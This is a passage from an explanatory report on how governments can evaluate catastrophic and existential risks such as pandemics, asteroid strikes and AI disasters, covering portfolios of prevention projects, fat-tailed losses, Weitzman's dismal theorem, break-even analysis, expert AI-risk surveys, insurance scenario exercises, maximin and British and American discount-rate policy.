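Even if every disaster is valued correctly, a government cannot decide about large risks one at a time, as Martin and Pindyck (2015) show in *Averting Catastrophes*. In one example, people consume 100 units today and would consume 100 later, but two disasters, say a plague and a drought, will each halve later consumption unless prevented. Preventing either one costs 35% of consumption both now and later. Again η is 2, and total utility is the sum for the two periods, multiplied by 100 to make it easier to read.

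| Choice | Consumption now | Consumption later | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent neither | 100 | 25 | −5.00 |
| Prevent one | 65 | 32.5 | −4.62 |
| Prevent both | 42.25 | 42.25 | −4.73 |

People would give up 40% of their consumption to prevent the plague if the drought were coming anyway, and 40% to prevent the drought if the plague were coming anyway. Each project costs 35%, so each passes its own cost-benefit test. But preventing both is worse than preventing one. Paying to stop the plague leaves people poorer, and they would then give up only 33% of what they have left to stop the drought, less than the 35% it costs.

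A second threat can also raise the value of preventing the first. People would pay 33% to prevent the plague if it were the only threat, but 40% when they also face the drought, because the drought makes them poorer later and so the plague's damage hurts more. Ignoring other dangers can therefore lead an analyst to undervalue a project, and ignoring the cost of other projects can lead to approving too many.

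Preventing the worst disaster first can be a mistake. In an example from Martin and Pindyck, people would give up 50% of consumption to prevent the largest of three disasters and 37.5% to prevent either of the other two. Preventing the largest costs 33% of consumption, and preventing each of the others costs 20%. The government should choose the largest if it can prevent only one, but if it can prevent any number, it should prevent the two lesser ones and not the largest.

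They also tried rough figures for seven real threats: a mega-virus, climate catastrophe, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods, storms and earthquakes. With η = 2, society should avert all except earthquakes and climate catastrophe. With η = 4, it should avert climate catastrophe but not bioterrorism, storms or earthquakes, even though averting any one of those three alone would be worth more than it costs. They acknowledge that many of the inputs are guesses, and the formula breaks down if extremely large losses are too likely (a "fat-tailed" risk). But the example shows how much the answer depends on η, which most cost-benefit analyses of regulations omit.

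The effect is small when the projects cost little. Shulman and Thornley's package would cost around 0.13% of US output a year, so paying for it would barely change the value of anything else. The result matters for proposals that would cost several per cent of output, or for many cheaper ones that together cost as much.

### What extinction adds

All of these methods can be applied to the people alive when disaster strikes. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the 99% war, because survivors could rebuild, and civilisation might then last for a very long time. He expected most people to disagree. If only deaths are counted, the last 1% adds about 82 million to a toll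 of 8.1 billion.

Beckstead, Singer and Wage illustrate Parfit's side of the argument with the eruption of the Toba volcano about 70,000 years ago. If it had wiped out humanity, the deaths at the time would have been trivial compared with the loss of the roughly 100 billion people who have lived since.

On the opposing view, nobody is harmed by never being born, so creating a person benefits no one. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* explains that, on this view, extinction is terrible because of the people it kills, and so not much worse than a disaster that kills nearly everyone. Someone who takes this view can still care about nuclear waste that will poison people in 2300, since those people will exist whatever we decide, whereas extinction would prevent future people from existing.

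*The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* estimates the loss if only existing people count. With 7.6 billion people alive, an average age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5, immediate extinction would lose about 247 billion years of life. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* includes future generations and uses 10^16 life-years, about 40,000 times as many. It considers spending $250 billion to reduce the chance of extinction from a biological disaster by a relative 1%. Under its three models, that chance ranges from about 2 in a million to 2% over a century, which gives a cost per life-year of $1,600 down to 12.5 cents. All of these costs are far below the $611,000 per life-year that HHS uses.

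If only the 247 billion life-years count, those costs rise 40,000-fold. Under the model with the highest risk, a life-year then costs $5,000 to $200,000, which still passes. Under the other two, it costs more than $700,000, which fails. Shulman and Thornley's claim that nobody needs to count future generations therefore holds if the risk is fairly high, as they believe it is. For someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely, the value of future lives can determine whether the cost passes.

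Counting future lives also requires an estimate of how many there will be. Newberry uses 10^14 if humanity stays on Earth and 10^27 if it spreads through the solar system. Suppose a project would break even at a 1-in-1,000 chance of extinction if we count only people alive today. Adding 10^14 future lives, each valued the same as a living person's, lowers the break-even chance to about 1 in 12 million. With 10^27, practically any chance of extinction rules the project out.

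Some calculations of this kind produce absurd budgets. RealClearScience describes one by the writer Bryan Walsh, who valued every present and future life at $50,000 and put the cost of extinction at $150 quintillion. He concluded that it would make sense to spend up to $750 trillion a year on preventing an asteroid strike, over nine times the world economy. That budget implies a yearly chance of extinction by asteroid of about 1 in 200,000. Newberry's figures imply about 1 in 15 billion, which would justify spending $10 billion a year to protect the same lives. Walsh's absurd result therefore came mostly from the probability he used, but with 10^27 lives the budget would be absurd at either probability.

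Shulman and Thornley think such results are a reason for governments not to use the argument at all. A government that took it seriously might have to cut pensions and medical care to build underground colonies, and voters would remove it from office. They propose counting future generations only as far as people alive today are willing to pay for them, for example by funding refuges that could help civilisation recover. Willingness to pay can include what people want for their descendants as well as for themselves. There may be some demand for such spending. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* reports surveys in which two-thirds of respondents thought society could meaningfully reduce the risk of extinction this century. However, their answers don't show that they would pay higher taxes to reduce it.

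They also object to a shortcut they find in Matheny's paper. An analyst includes future generations when calculating a cost per life-year, then compares the result with a limit that agencies set for people alive today. Almost any measure against extinction looks cost-effective by that test, and a government that funded every such measure would soon spend more than most of its citizens would accept.

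## Deciding when the probability of disaster is unknown

Engineered pandemics and AI disasters have no record comparable to the one astronomers have for asteroid impacts, so most studies of them rely on heavy assumptions, simulations or expert opinion, according to *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty*. The size of a possible disaster is as uncertain as its probability and can matter more.

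### Fat tails

Suppose each year brings a 1% chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Deadlier events are rarer, and the chance that the toll reaches x is

P(toll ≥ x) = 1% × (x / 1,000)^−a

The exponent a sets how quickly the chance of an event falls as its death toll rises. With a = 2, an event ten times as deadly is 100 times less likely. With a = 1 it is ten times less likely, and with a = 0.5 only about three times.

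To find the expected deaths per year, add up the chance that the toll reaches 1, the chance that it reaches 2, and so on up to 8 billion, roughly the number of people alive. The first 1,000 deaths contribute 10 in every case (1,000 × 1%), and the rest depends on a:

| a | Yearly chance of at least 1 million deaths | Yearly chance that everyone dies | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 6,400 trillion | 20 |
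| 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 800 million | 170 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 3,200 | 1 in 280,000 | 57,000 |

With a = 0.5, half of the expected deaths come from the outcome in which everyone dies, so the expected toll depends heavily on the maximum possible toll. If the worst possible event killed 80 million people instead of 8 billion, the 57,000 would fall to about 5,600, while the 20 would not change. With no maximum, the expected toll is infinite whenever a is 1 or less.

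Past events give little help in choosing between the rows. At 1% a year, a century produces one such event on average. If it kills 3,000 people, the likelihood of that toll differs by a factor of at most 1.5 across the three exponents. Even ten events, which would take about a thousand years, would leave a standard error of about a third of the estimate of a. Yet at $14.2 million per expected death, removing the risk is worth $280 million a year if a is 2 and $800 billion a year if a is 0.5.

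Economists call a tail "fat" when the chance of an extreme outcome falls more slowly than exponentially. All three rows above are fat-tailed. In *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, Pindyck (2010) compared a fat-tailed forecast of global warming with a thin-tailed one, choosing them so that both gave about a 10% chance of at least 4.5°C. The fat-tailed forecast gave a 4.1% chance of at least 10°C and a 1.7% chance of at least 20°C, while the thin-tailed one gave 0.7% and 1 in 22,000. Pindyck knew of no data that could show which forecast was right.

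### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman (2009) argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that this kind of ignorance can make the expected loss unlimited. He compared consumption today, set at 1, with consumption C about two centuries from now, after any climate damage, and calculated how much people should give up today to guarantee one extra unit of consumption then. The answer depends on marginal utility, the gain in utility from a little more consumption, which equals C^−η, where η is the same parameter that Martin and Pindyck used. With η = 2, an extra unit is worth 100 times as much to people whose consumption has fallen to a tenth of today's level as it is to people today.

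The argument then runs as follows:

1. Let Y be the natural logarithm of C. Suppose Y follows a bell curve whose mean is known but whose spread, s, is not. (Weitzman allows many other shapes.)
2. People estimate s from n past observations, starting from a prior belief that favours no particular scale. The prior is proportional to s^−k, where k measures its strength.
3. Since s may be larger than the observations suggest, people must average over its possible values. The result is a distribution for Y with a fat tail, in which the probability of a very large fall shrinks only as a power of its size, with exponent n + k.
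4. Marginal utility in terms of Y is e^(−ηY), which grows exponentially as Y falls. Exponential growth eventually beats any power, so the expected marginal utility is infinite, however large n is.

Weitzman did not take this result to mean, as it literally does, that people should give up nearly everything today to provide slightly more for the future. He set a floor on consumption, the level at which a society dies, and linked it to something like the value of a statistical life for a whole civilisation. With η = 2, a value of 100 years' consumption per person puts the floor at 1% of today's consumption, and a value ten times larger puts it at 0.1%. The "dismal theorem" is that, for any fixed amount of evidence, expected marginal utility rises without limit as this value rises.

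The floor on consumption makes the answer finite, but the answer depends heavily on where the floor is set. Marginal utility is about 10,000 at the higher floor and about 1 million at the lower one. Even if consumption were ten times less likely to fall to the lower floor, that outcome would add ten times as much to the expected value. With a fixed floor, the estimate eventually settles as evidence accumulates, but nobody knows where the floor should be. Weitzman concluded that analysts cannot exclude the worst outcomes as too speculative unless strong prior knowledge limits the total damage, as when a danger threatens only a small part of a society's wealth.

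### Replies from Nordhaus and Pindyck

William Nordhaus, the Yale economist who built one of the main models of climate costs, found the theorem's assumptions very strong. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he pointed out that the theorem requires marginal utility to rise without limit as consumption approaches zero. A society with such preferences would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the probability of impact were 10^−1,000,000.

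The tail must also be fat enough. Nordhaus estimated its exponent from falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. It was about 4.2 for falls of at least 15% and about 2.4 for falls of more than 70%. Using 3 as a round value, he calculated that expected marginal utility becomes infinite only if η is at least 4, which is higher than people's behaviour normally suggests. But his formula seems to set this threshold one unit too high. If the chance that consumption falls below c shrinks as c³, the expected value of c^−η is already infinite at η = 3. Pindyck puts the plausible range for η at 1.5 to 4, so the historical record is weaker evidence against Weitzman than Nordhaus thought. Most of these countries could also trade with neighbours that had not collapsed, which the survivors of a worldwide disaster could not do.

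Nordhaus's best point is that the theorem does not model the effect of any policy. If some asteroids are too big for anyone to deflect, they may dominate the expected loss without affecting the choice between policies, because the loss is the same under each. A regulator needs to know how much a rule changes the chance of the worst outcomes, which is different from the chance itself but may be as hard to estimate.

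Pindyck accepted that the tail may be fat and put a cap on marginal utility instead. In his example, warming of T degrees reduces consumption to 1/(1 + T) of its normal level, η is 2, and marginal utility stops rising at some temperature. His formulas give the following expected values for an extra unit of consumption, which would be worth 1 in a world without warming:

| Marginal utility stops rising at | Consumption lost at that point | Thin tail | Fat tail |
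|---|---|---|---|
| 6°C | 86% | 11.2 | 9.0 |
| 10°C | 91% | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 20°C | 95% | 13.0 | 20.8 |
| Never | – | 13.0 | Infinite |

With the cap at 6°C, the thin-tailed forecast justifies spending more on prevention than the fat-tailed one, because it gives a higher chance of moderate warming (22% against 16% for at least 3°C). A fat tail alone is therefore not enough to justify a stricter policy. But the last column more than doubles as the cap rises from 6°C to 20°C, which is what worried Weitzman.

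If a disaster is measured in deaths, the number of people alive caps the possible loss. Counting future generations removes that cap, because nobody knows how many people there will be. The philosopher Corey Dethier argues that Nordhaus and Weitzman disagree less about evidence or theory than about which possibilities policymakers should consider. An agency has to decide which possibilities to consider before it can calculate anything.

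### Break-even analysis in agency practice

The 2003 Circular A-4 tells analysts to carry out a "threshold" or "break-even" analysis when effects they cannot quantify are likely to be important. The Biden administration's 2023 draft advised analysts to show how much a rule would have to reduce the probability of a catastrophe to break even. Analysts can still do this calculation under the 2003 text by solving for the probability, as in the dam example.

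The Department of Homeland Security used break-even analysis in 2007 when it proposed REAL ID, a set of security standards for state driving licences. It estimated the cost at $23.1 billion over ten years, or about $2.3 billion a year, but could not say how many terrorist attacks better licences would prevent. It therefore calculated how much the rule would have to cut the yearly chance of an attack like those of September 11, 2001, to break even. The required cut was 3.6 percentage points if it counted only the immediate losses from the 2001 attacks ($63.9 billion), and 0.61 points if it also counted longer-run losses ($374.7 billion in total).

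The first figure is hard to reach. If attacks on that scale happen less than once in 28 years, their yearly chance is below 3.6%, and even preventing all of them would not cover the cost. The second figure is possible, but it seems hard to check whether licences had that much effect. The final rule of January 2008 was cheaper, at $9.9 billion over ten years, and the same arithmetic then gives about 1.5 and 0.26 points.

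Break-even analysis works best when the break-even probability is far from any plausible estimate. Newberry's asteroid search passed the break-even test by a factor of 400, so his guess about early warning hardly affects the conclusion. In the REAL ID case, reasonable people could put the true effect on either side of the break-even point, but the calculation at least made clear what they disagreed about.

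### What experts estimate for AI

Expert estimates are the obvious numbers to compare with a break-even probability, but for AI they vary widely. In late 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Respondents who were asked about the same outcome resulting specifically from humans' inability to control AI gave a median of 10%. The narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one, so the estimates partly reflect how the questions were worded.

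Paying forecasters to deliberate did not bring agreement either. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and domain experts put it at 3%. The institute then brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics for eight weeks of discussion. The concerned group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. A rule that is worthwhile only if the risk is above 1% would be easily justified by the concerned group's estimate but not by the sceptics'.

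These surveys and forecasts all predate the AI systems of 2025 and 2026, and they cover outcomes so broad that we may never learn who was right. In 2025, the institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to estimate the yearly chance of a more specific outcome, a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimated 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems, and falling back to 0.4% if a combination of safeguards were also in place. Most experts did not expect AI to reach that level until after 2030, but tests found that OpenAI's o3 model had already reached it in the spring of 2025.

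An agency can use an estimate of 1.2 added percentage points a year, but that estimate doesn't specify how large the epidemic would be. Suppose death tolls above 100,000 follow the same kind of curve as in the earlier example, again capped at 8 billion. The expected number of additional deaths is 2,400 a year with a = 2, about 15,000 with a = 1 and about 680,000 with a = 0.5. So even if everyone agreed on the probability, the expected harm would be uncertain by a factor of nearly 300.

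### Asking insurers to price imagined disasters

Experts can only assess disasters that someone has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) contrasts AI with a new drug that may damage the liver. Doctors know what liver damage looks like and only need to find out how often the drug causes it, but nobody can yet list everything that might go wrong with AI. The paper divides possible disasters into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that nobody has imagined. An estimate based only on history leaves out the last two groups. To move disasters from the third group into the second, the paper proposes a repeated process in which one team writes detailed scenarios and a separate team of insurance underwriters estimates the probability and cost of each.

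The US government already runs something similar for terrorism. Under a 2002 law, the Treasury shares the largest terrorism losses with private insurers, and since 2016 it has collected data from them in an annual "data call". The Treasury describes an imaginary attack in detail, and each insurer calculates what it would have to pay. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists hijack a cargo plane full of fuel and blow it up over data centres in Virginia, while a cyberattack takes down a large cloud provider for up to a week. Participation is compulsory for all but the smallest insurers, and the programme costs only $4 million to $7 million a year. In one modelled case, an attack on nuclear power plants caused losses of more than $240 billion.

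In August 2026, Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit proposed in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* that the government set up a similar exercise for AI. They argue that insurers, unlike the people who run war games, have the staff and habits for estimating losses, and that even noisy estimates would draw attention to cheap precautions. They also expect the discipline of underwriting to calm exaggerated fears.

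That last claim is doubtful for an exact copy of the terrorism exercise, in which insurers estimate the cost of a scenario they are told to assume. They don't estimate how likely it is, so the exercise cannot show that a scenario is far-fetched. The 2025 version of the idea does include probabilities, but the underwriters would have no more experience of AI disasters than anyone else. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* identifies missing data on the frequency and size of losses as a basic obstacle to pricing any AI insurance.

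Loss estimates would still be useful for break-even analysis, which requires the size of a disaster but not its probability. If a disaster would cause a loss of $240 billion, a rule that costs $1 billion a year breaks even if it reduces the yearly chance of that disaster by 0.42 percentage points. An agency would have to add the value of the deaths itself, because insurers count what their policies pay, which is usually far less than $14.2 million per person.

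The exercise is also limited to disasters that the insurance industry would survive. Carpenter et al. accept that an AI disaster might be global and set off others, in which case the programme would have to grow far beyond its present form. Trout (2024) proposes that the government insure AI developers against catastrophic losses, but concedes that the financial argument for this fails for existential risks, since governments could not pay for those either.

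### Choosing the best worst case

Someone who thinks all estimates of the probability of disaster are useless can decide without them. Under the maximin rule, a decision-maker picks the option whose worst possible result is least bad. Suppose banning a product would cost $1 billion whatever happens, while allowing it would bring either a gain of $50 billion or a loss of $2 billion. Maximin favours the ban because losing $1 billion is better than losing $2 billion, and it would still favour the ban if the gain were $50 trillion.

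The economist John Harsanyi objected in the 1970s that nobody could live by this rule. Someone who followed it strictly could never cross a road, and would have to keep a dull job in New York rather than take a much better one in Chicago, because the plane to Chicago might crash.

In a 2020 article, Sunstein agrees that maximin is generally a terrible idea for regulation but finds it attractive in four situations. In two of them, the worst case is either fairly likely, or unlikely but so bad that removing it passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. Maximizing expected value would lead to the same choice in both. The other two are fat tails and Knightian uncertainty, where nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes. Even then, he is wary of maximin if removing the danger would be very expensive or would mean giving up very large gains. New technologies may have a small or unknown chance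 of bringing what he calls "miracles", and maximin gives these no weight because it considers only the worst case.

Maximin therefore has a modest but reasonable role. It gives even an official who distrusts every estimate of the risk a reason to support cheap precautions, such as the $10 billion for AI safety in Shulman and Thornley's package. It is a poor guide to whether a company should release a model that might speed up medical research, because withholding the model could also lead to many deaths.

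Maximin can also fail to guide a decision. If a company is deciding whether to release a dangerous model and a competitor may release a similar one, the worst case is the same whatever the company does. Releasing and holding back then rank equally under maximin, even if holding back would halve the chance of disaster.

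## Discounting future harms and benefits

The expected harm of a disaster also depends on when it would happen, because governments give a cost or benefit less weight the further away it is. The social discount rate is the yearly rate at which the weight falls. At a rate r, something worth X in t years has a present value of

X / (1 + r)^t

At 3%, a loss of $100 million in 50 years has a present value of $23 million, because $23 million invested today at 3% above inflation would grow to $100 million by then. The share of its weight that a harm keeps depends heavily on the rate:

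| Years until the harm | At 2% | At 3% | At 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 74% | 51% |
| 50 | 37% | 23% | 3% |
| 100 | 14% | 5% | 0.1% |
| 200 | 2% | 0.3% | 0.0001% |

Discounting at an annual rate r multiplies the break-even probability of a harm t years away by (1 + r)^t. The $200 million dam discussed earlier had a 2% break-even chance of collapse. If the benefits came immediately but the dam could collapse only 50 years from now, that chance would rise to 5.4% at a 2% discount rate, 8.8% at 3% and 59% at 7%. An analyst using the 7% rate could therefore approve a dam that was more likely than not to collapse on 1,000 people.

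Although lives can't be invested like money, analysts usually discount the dollar value of preventing a death, called the value of a statistical life (VSL). The VSL grows as people become richer. If it grows by 1.5% a year, it offsets about half of a 3% discount rate, and a death 50 years away keeps 48% of its weight instead of 23%. An analyst who applies the 3% rate without raising the VSL therefore gives that death about half the weight it should have.

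### The Ramsey rule

The standard formula for the rate comes from a 1928 paper on saving by Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher:

r = δ + η × g

Here δ is pure time preference, the rate at which wellbeing counts for less merely because it comes later, and g is the yearly growth of consumption per person. The parameter η, which Martin and Pindyck also used, sets how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer.

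Suppose consumption grows by 2% a year and η is 2. An extra dollar next year will add 1.02^−2, or 0.961, times as much utility as an extra dollar now, so it is worth 3.9% less just because its owner will be richer. If δ is 0.5%, dividing by 1.005 gives 0.956, which corresponds to a discount rate of 4.56%. The rule gives 0.5% + 2 × 2%, or 4.5%, which is a good approximation when the rates are small.

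The second term is based on the assumption that people in the future will be richer. If a disaster halved consumption over the next 50 years, an extra dollar at the end of that period would add four times as much utility as it does today, or 3.1 times after allowing for δ. The discount rate would be negative, so protecting those people would be worth more than giving people the same protection today.

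### American rates since 2003

The 2003 version of Circular A-4 tells agencies to report results at discount rates of both 3% and 7%. The 7% rate is an estimate of the average pre-tax return on private capital, which matters when a rule displaces investment. The 3% rate is roughly what savers had earned on long-term government bonds after inflation, which matters when a rule mainly reduces consumption. Where a rule has important effects on future generations, agencies may add a calculation at a lower positive rate.

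The November 2023 version replaced both with a single rate of 2%, based on more recent bond returns, and a schedule that lowered the rate to 1.1% over the long run. It took effect for most final rules only on January 1, 2025. President Trump signed the order restoring the 2003 text on January 31, 2025, and the Federal Register published it on February 6. The EPA and HHS were still following the 2003 text in 2026.

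Raising the discount rate from 2% to 3% cuts the present value of a harm 50 years away by 39%, and raising it from 2% to 7% cuts it by 91%.

### The British change of 2026

According to HM Treasury, Britain moved in 2003 from a discount rate based on private returns to one based on social time preference. The Treasury's *Discounting Green Book supplementary guidance* (February 2026) still set the rate at 3.5%, the sum of 0.5% for pure time preference, 1% for "catastrophic risk" and 2% for growth, with η at 1. It set lower rates of 3% for effects more than 30 years away and 2.5% for those more than 75 years away.

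Effects on health and life had a separate rate of 1.5%, which left out the growth term on the grounds that an extra year of life does not lose value as incomes rise. In *The Social Discount Rate Shift*, a director of York Health Economics Consortium adds that people cannot save or trade health as they can money. He also notes that people do trade health between years when choosing between two descriptions of a whole life, so some discounting of health may still make sense.

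The Treasury ordered a review because of complaints that the Green Book was poor at assessing "transformational" projects, according to HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025 One year on* (2026). The economists Freeman and Groom delivered their conclusions on June 30 in *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (2026). They lowered expected growth to 1.5%, since the old 2% was the average for 1949 to 1999, and raised η to 1.25. With δ still at 0.5%, the Ramsey rule gives 2.375%. They subtracted 0.5 percentage points for rare disasters, which leaves 1.875%, and settled on 2% after comparing that figure with bond yields, foreign practice and a survey. They then added 1 percentage point because most public projects bring the largest benefits when the economy is doing well and people need the money least.

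They recommended a discount rate of 3% for ordinary projects and 1.5% for "social insurance" projects, such as pandemic preparedness, which bring the largest benefits when society is in serious trouble.

| | Treasury guidance, February 2026 | Freeman and Groom, ordinary projects | Freeman and Groom, social insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate in years 0–30 | 3.5% | 3% | 1.5% |
| Rate in years 31–75 | 3% | 2.5% | 1% |
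| Rate in years 76–125 | 2.5% | 2.25% | 0.75% |
| Weight left after 50 years | 20% | 25% | 52% |
| Weight left after 100 years | 5% | 8% | 34% |

They also recommended abolishing the separate health rate. Analysts would convert health effects into money for each year and discount them like anything else. If the value of health rises by 2% a year, Freeman and Groom expect little difference from the old practice, since 3.5% less 2% is 1.5%, the old health rate. With the new 3% rate, the net rate is nearer 1%, so future health would count for somewhat more.

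The Treasury said on September 4 that it would lower the discount rate (Reuters, *Britain eases infrastructure approval rules to boost investment*, 2026). It published a formal response on October 28 (EconoTimes, *HM Treasury Adds Green Book Discount Rate Review Response*, 2026), and the Chancellor confirmed in the Budget that the rate would fall from 3.5% to 3%. Ministers accepted 15 of the 23 recommendations in full and five in part, and promised to review the rate every five years, according to the University of York (2026), where Freeman works.

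A change in the discount rate can make an old commitment look more expensive. In September an opposition MP asked how the new rate affected the cost of Britain's 99-year agreement with Mauritius over the Chagos Islands. The minister replied that the payments were still £101 million a year in today's money and only the forecast present value had changed (UK Parliament, *Chagos Islands*, 2026). If the payments were level, their present value would be about £2.9 billion under the old schedule of discount rates and £3.3 billion under the one Freeman and Groom recommended.

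### Why the rate declines

The British schedule and the 2023 American one both use discount rates that decline over time because nobody knows the right rate for the distant future. Suppose the true rate is equally likely to be 1% or 7%. A harm 100 years away keeps 37% of its weight at 1% and 0.1% at 7%. The right weight is the average of the two, 18.5%, which is equivalent to a single rate of about 1.7%. Discounting at the average rate, 4%, would give the harm only 2% of its full weight, about a ninth as much.

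The same calculation gives 3.9% for one year, 3.5% for ten years, 2.3% for 50 and 1.4% for 200. The rate falls toward 1% because the 7% case contributes almost nothing to the average over long periods. Each of these figures is an average rate over the whole period, whereas each rate in the British schedule applies only to its own band of years. In the example, the rate for the hundredth year alone is 1.02%.

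Weitzman argued in 1998 that when future interest rates are uncertain, the distant future should be discounted at close to the lowest possible rate. The French economist Christian Gollier later showed that averaging future values instead of present values gives the opposite answer. A dollar invested for a century grows to $2.70 at 1% or $868 at 7%. If the two rates are equally likely, the average is $435, which corresponds to 6.3% a year, close to the highest possible rate. In 2010 Gollier and Weitzman resolved the puzzle together. They showed that the long-run rate declines towards the lowest possible value once an analyst weights each outcome by how much people would value an extra dollar in it.

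How fast the discount rate should decline is an empirical question. Freeman and Groom examined British consumption from 1830 to 2025 and found that ordinary fluctuations in growth barely lower the long-run rate. The rate falls mainly because of uncertainty about whether growth will settle at a lower level. Many people in their survey expected growth to drop from 1.5% to 1% over the next century, which with η at 1.25 would lower the rate by about 0.6 points. Their models gave a decline of 0.75 points over 100 years, compared with a full point in the Treasury's old schedule. They found that beyond 125 years, tiny changes in the assumptions alter the answer so much that analysts should model people's welfare directly instead of using a standard rate.

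### Catastrophe inside the discount rate

The old British discount rate included 1% for catastrophic risk. The HM Treasury guidance describes this as an allowance for unpredictable events that appraisals normally leave out, plus a small premium for the link between projects and the wider economy. Freeman and Groom found that it mixed existential risk, individual mortality and the risk that a project becomes obsolete, in unspecified amounts.

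A discount rate can include extinction risk because a benefit is worth nothing if nobody is alive to receive it. If humanity has a 1% chance of dying out each year, a benefit due in 100 years has only a 37% chance of reaching anyone, which is equivalent to discounting it at 1% a year. A constant hazard rate, the yearly chance of disaster given that it has not happened yet, therefore works like an addition to the discount rate r. Taken literally, though, 1% a year means a 63% chance of extinction within a century. Freeman and Groom conclude that the 1% rate overstates the risk of societal collapse. Ord's estimates, which imply about a 17% chance of catastrophe over the century, correspond to only 0.19% a year.

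Including the extinction hazard rate in a fixed discount rate works for evaluating a hospital or a railway, which has no effect on the hazard, but it fails for a policy meant to change that hazard. Suppose the hazard rate is 0.2% a year and a programme would halve it permanently. An analyst who kept the discount rate fixed would leave out the programme's main benefit.

Suppose each year in which humanity survives has a value of 1. The future is then worth about 1 / (δ + h), where δ is the rate of pure time preference and h is the annual extinction hazard. If δ is 0.5%, halving h from 0.2% to 0.1% raises the value from 143 to 167, a gain equal to 24 years of everyone's wellbeing. If δ is zero, the value rises from 500 to 1,000. The analyst has to calculate the chance of survival separately for each option and take the hazard out of the discount rate to avoid counting it twice. The same method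 covers an AI release that adds a one-off 1% chance of extinction, which reduces the expected value of everything that comes later by 1%, including the benefits of AI.

By contrast, the risk of a disaster that leaves survivors lowers the discount rate, because survivors would be poorer and an extra pound would do them more good. Freeman and Groom therefore subtract 0.5 percentage points for rare disasters and recommend a still lower rate for social insurance, such as pandemic protection and measures against the largest terrorist attacks. Defences against an epidemic that someone started with the help of AI seem to qualify too.

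The lower rate is a crude way to reward such projects. With η at 1.25, an extra pound is worth 2.4 times as much to someone whose consumption has halved, whether the disaster comes next year or in 30 years. But using a discount rate of 1.5% instead of 3% raises the present value of a benefit by only 1.5% if it comes next year, and by 55% if it comes in 30 years. If a pandemic could come soon, analysts would do better to apply the 2.4 multiplier directly to the benefits.

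### The dispute over pure time preference

Ramsey thought it "ethically indefensible" to value later enjoyment less merely because it is later. Nicholas Stern took the same view in his 2006 review of climate economics for the British government, and set δ at 0.1% only to allow for the chance of extinction. The February 2026 Treasury guidance partly followed Stern by requiring analysts to repeat the calculation with δ at zero for projects lasting more than 50 years. This raises the weight of an effect in 100 years from 5.1% to 7.7%.

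Nordhaus replied in 2007 that the discount rate should match how people actually save and invest. He used a δ of 1.5% and an η of 2, which with growth of about 2% gives a rate of 5.5%. Stern's figures give 1.4%. A harm in 100 years keeps 25% of its weight at Stern's rate and 0.5% at Nordhaus's. Only 1.4 of the 4.1 percentage points between the two rates come from δ. The rest comes from growth and η, so people can agree with Stern that all generations matter equally and still reach a rate much closer to Nordhaus's.

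Nordhaus also tested Stern's δ of 0.1% on an imaginary flaw in the climate that would cost 0.1% of consumption every year from 2200 onwards. With η at 1, economic growth cancels out, and the loss in utility is 0.001 × e^(−0.001 × 195) / 0.001, or 0.82. People today should then be willing to give up 56% of a year's consumption to remove the flaw, although the beneficiaries would probably be far richer. Raising only δ, to 1.5%, cuts the figure to about 0.4%.

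The economist Partha Dasgupta made a related objection, mainly to Stern's low η. If investments return 4% and δ is 0.1%, then with η at 1 the Ramsey rule implies that consumption should grow by 3.9% a year. In a simple economy, that means reinvesting 3.9 / 4, or 97.5%, of all income. With η at 2, people would reinvest about half, so a near-zero δ looks much less extreme when η is higher.

These examples show that a near-zero δ can require large sacrifices from people today, but they don't show that later people matter less. Market rates reflect how people trade their own consumption between years, and nobody born in 2150 takes part in those markets. Market returns are still relevant, because money that earns 4% elsewhere might help people in 2150 more than a project that earns 1%, provided someone invests it and passes it on.

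Freeman and Groom found little good evidence on which value of δ society prefers and kept it at 0.5%. They would drop the second calculation, which sets δ to zero, and instead publish undiscounted costs and benefits year by year so that officials can discuss fairness between generations separately. That gives officials more information about who gains and when, but it removes a simple test of how much the conclusion depends on δ.

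For extinction, the conclusion depends heavily on δ. The biosecurity estimate of 10^16 future life-years equals eight billion people living for more than a million years. A δ of 0.5% reduces that total more than 6,000-fold, to about 1.6 trillion life-years.

### When the danger is near

For harms within the next decade or so, the discount rate matters much less. The $1.27 trillion benefit of Shulman and Thornley's package, discounted over ten years, is worth $646 billion at 7%, $945 billion at 3% and $1.09 trillion at 1.5%. Going from 7%, the highest American rate, to no discounting doesn't quite double the benefit, whereas forecasters and domain experts in the 2022 tournament differed eightfold on the chance of extinction from AI. Someone who expects the main danger from AI within ten years should put most of the effort into estimating its probability.

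If the benefits and harms of a decision arrive together, the discount rate cancels out. A high rate favours going ahead if the benefits come first, and caution if the danger comes first and the benefits build up over decades. The rate therefore affects how long it is worth waiting before launching a superintelligent system.

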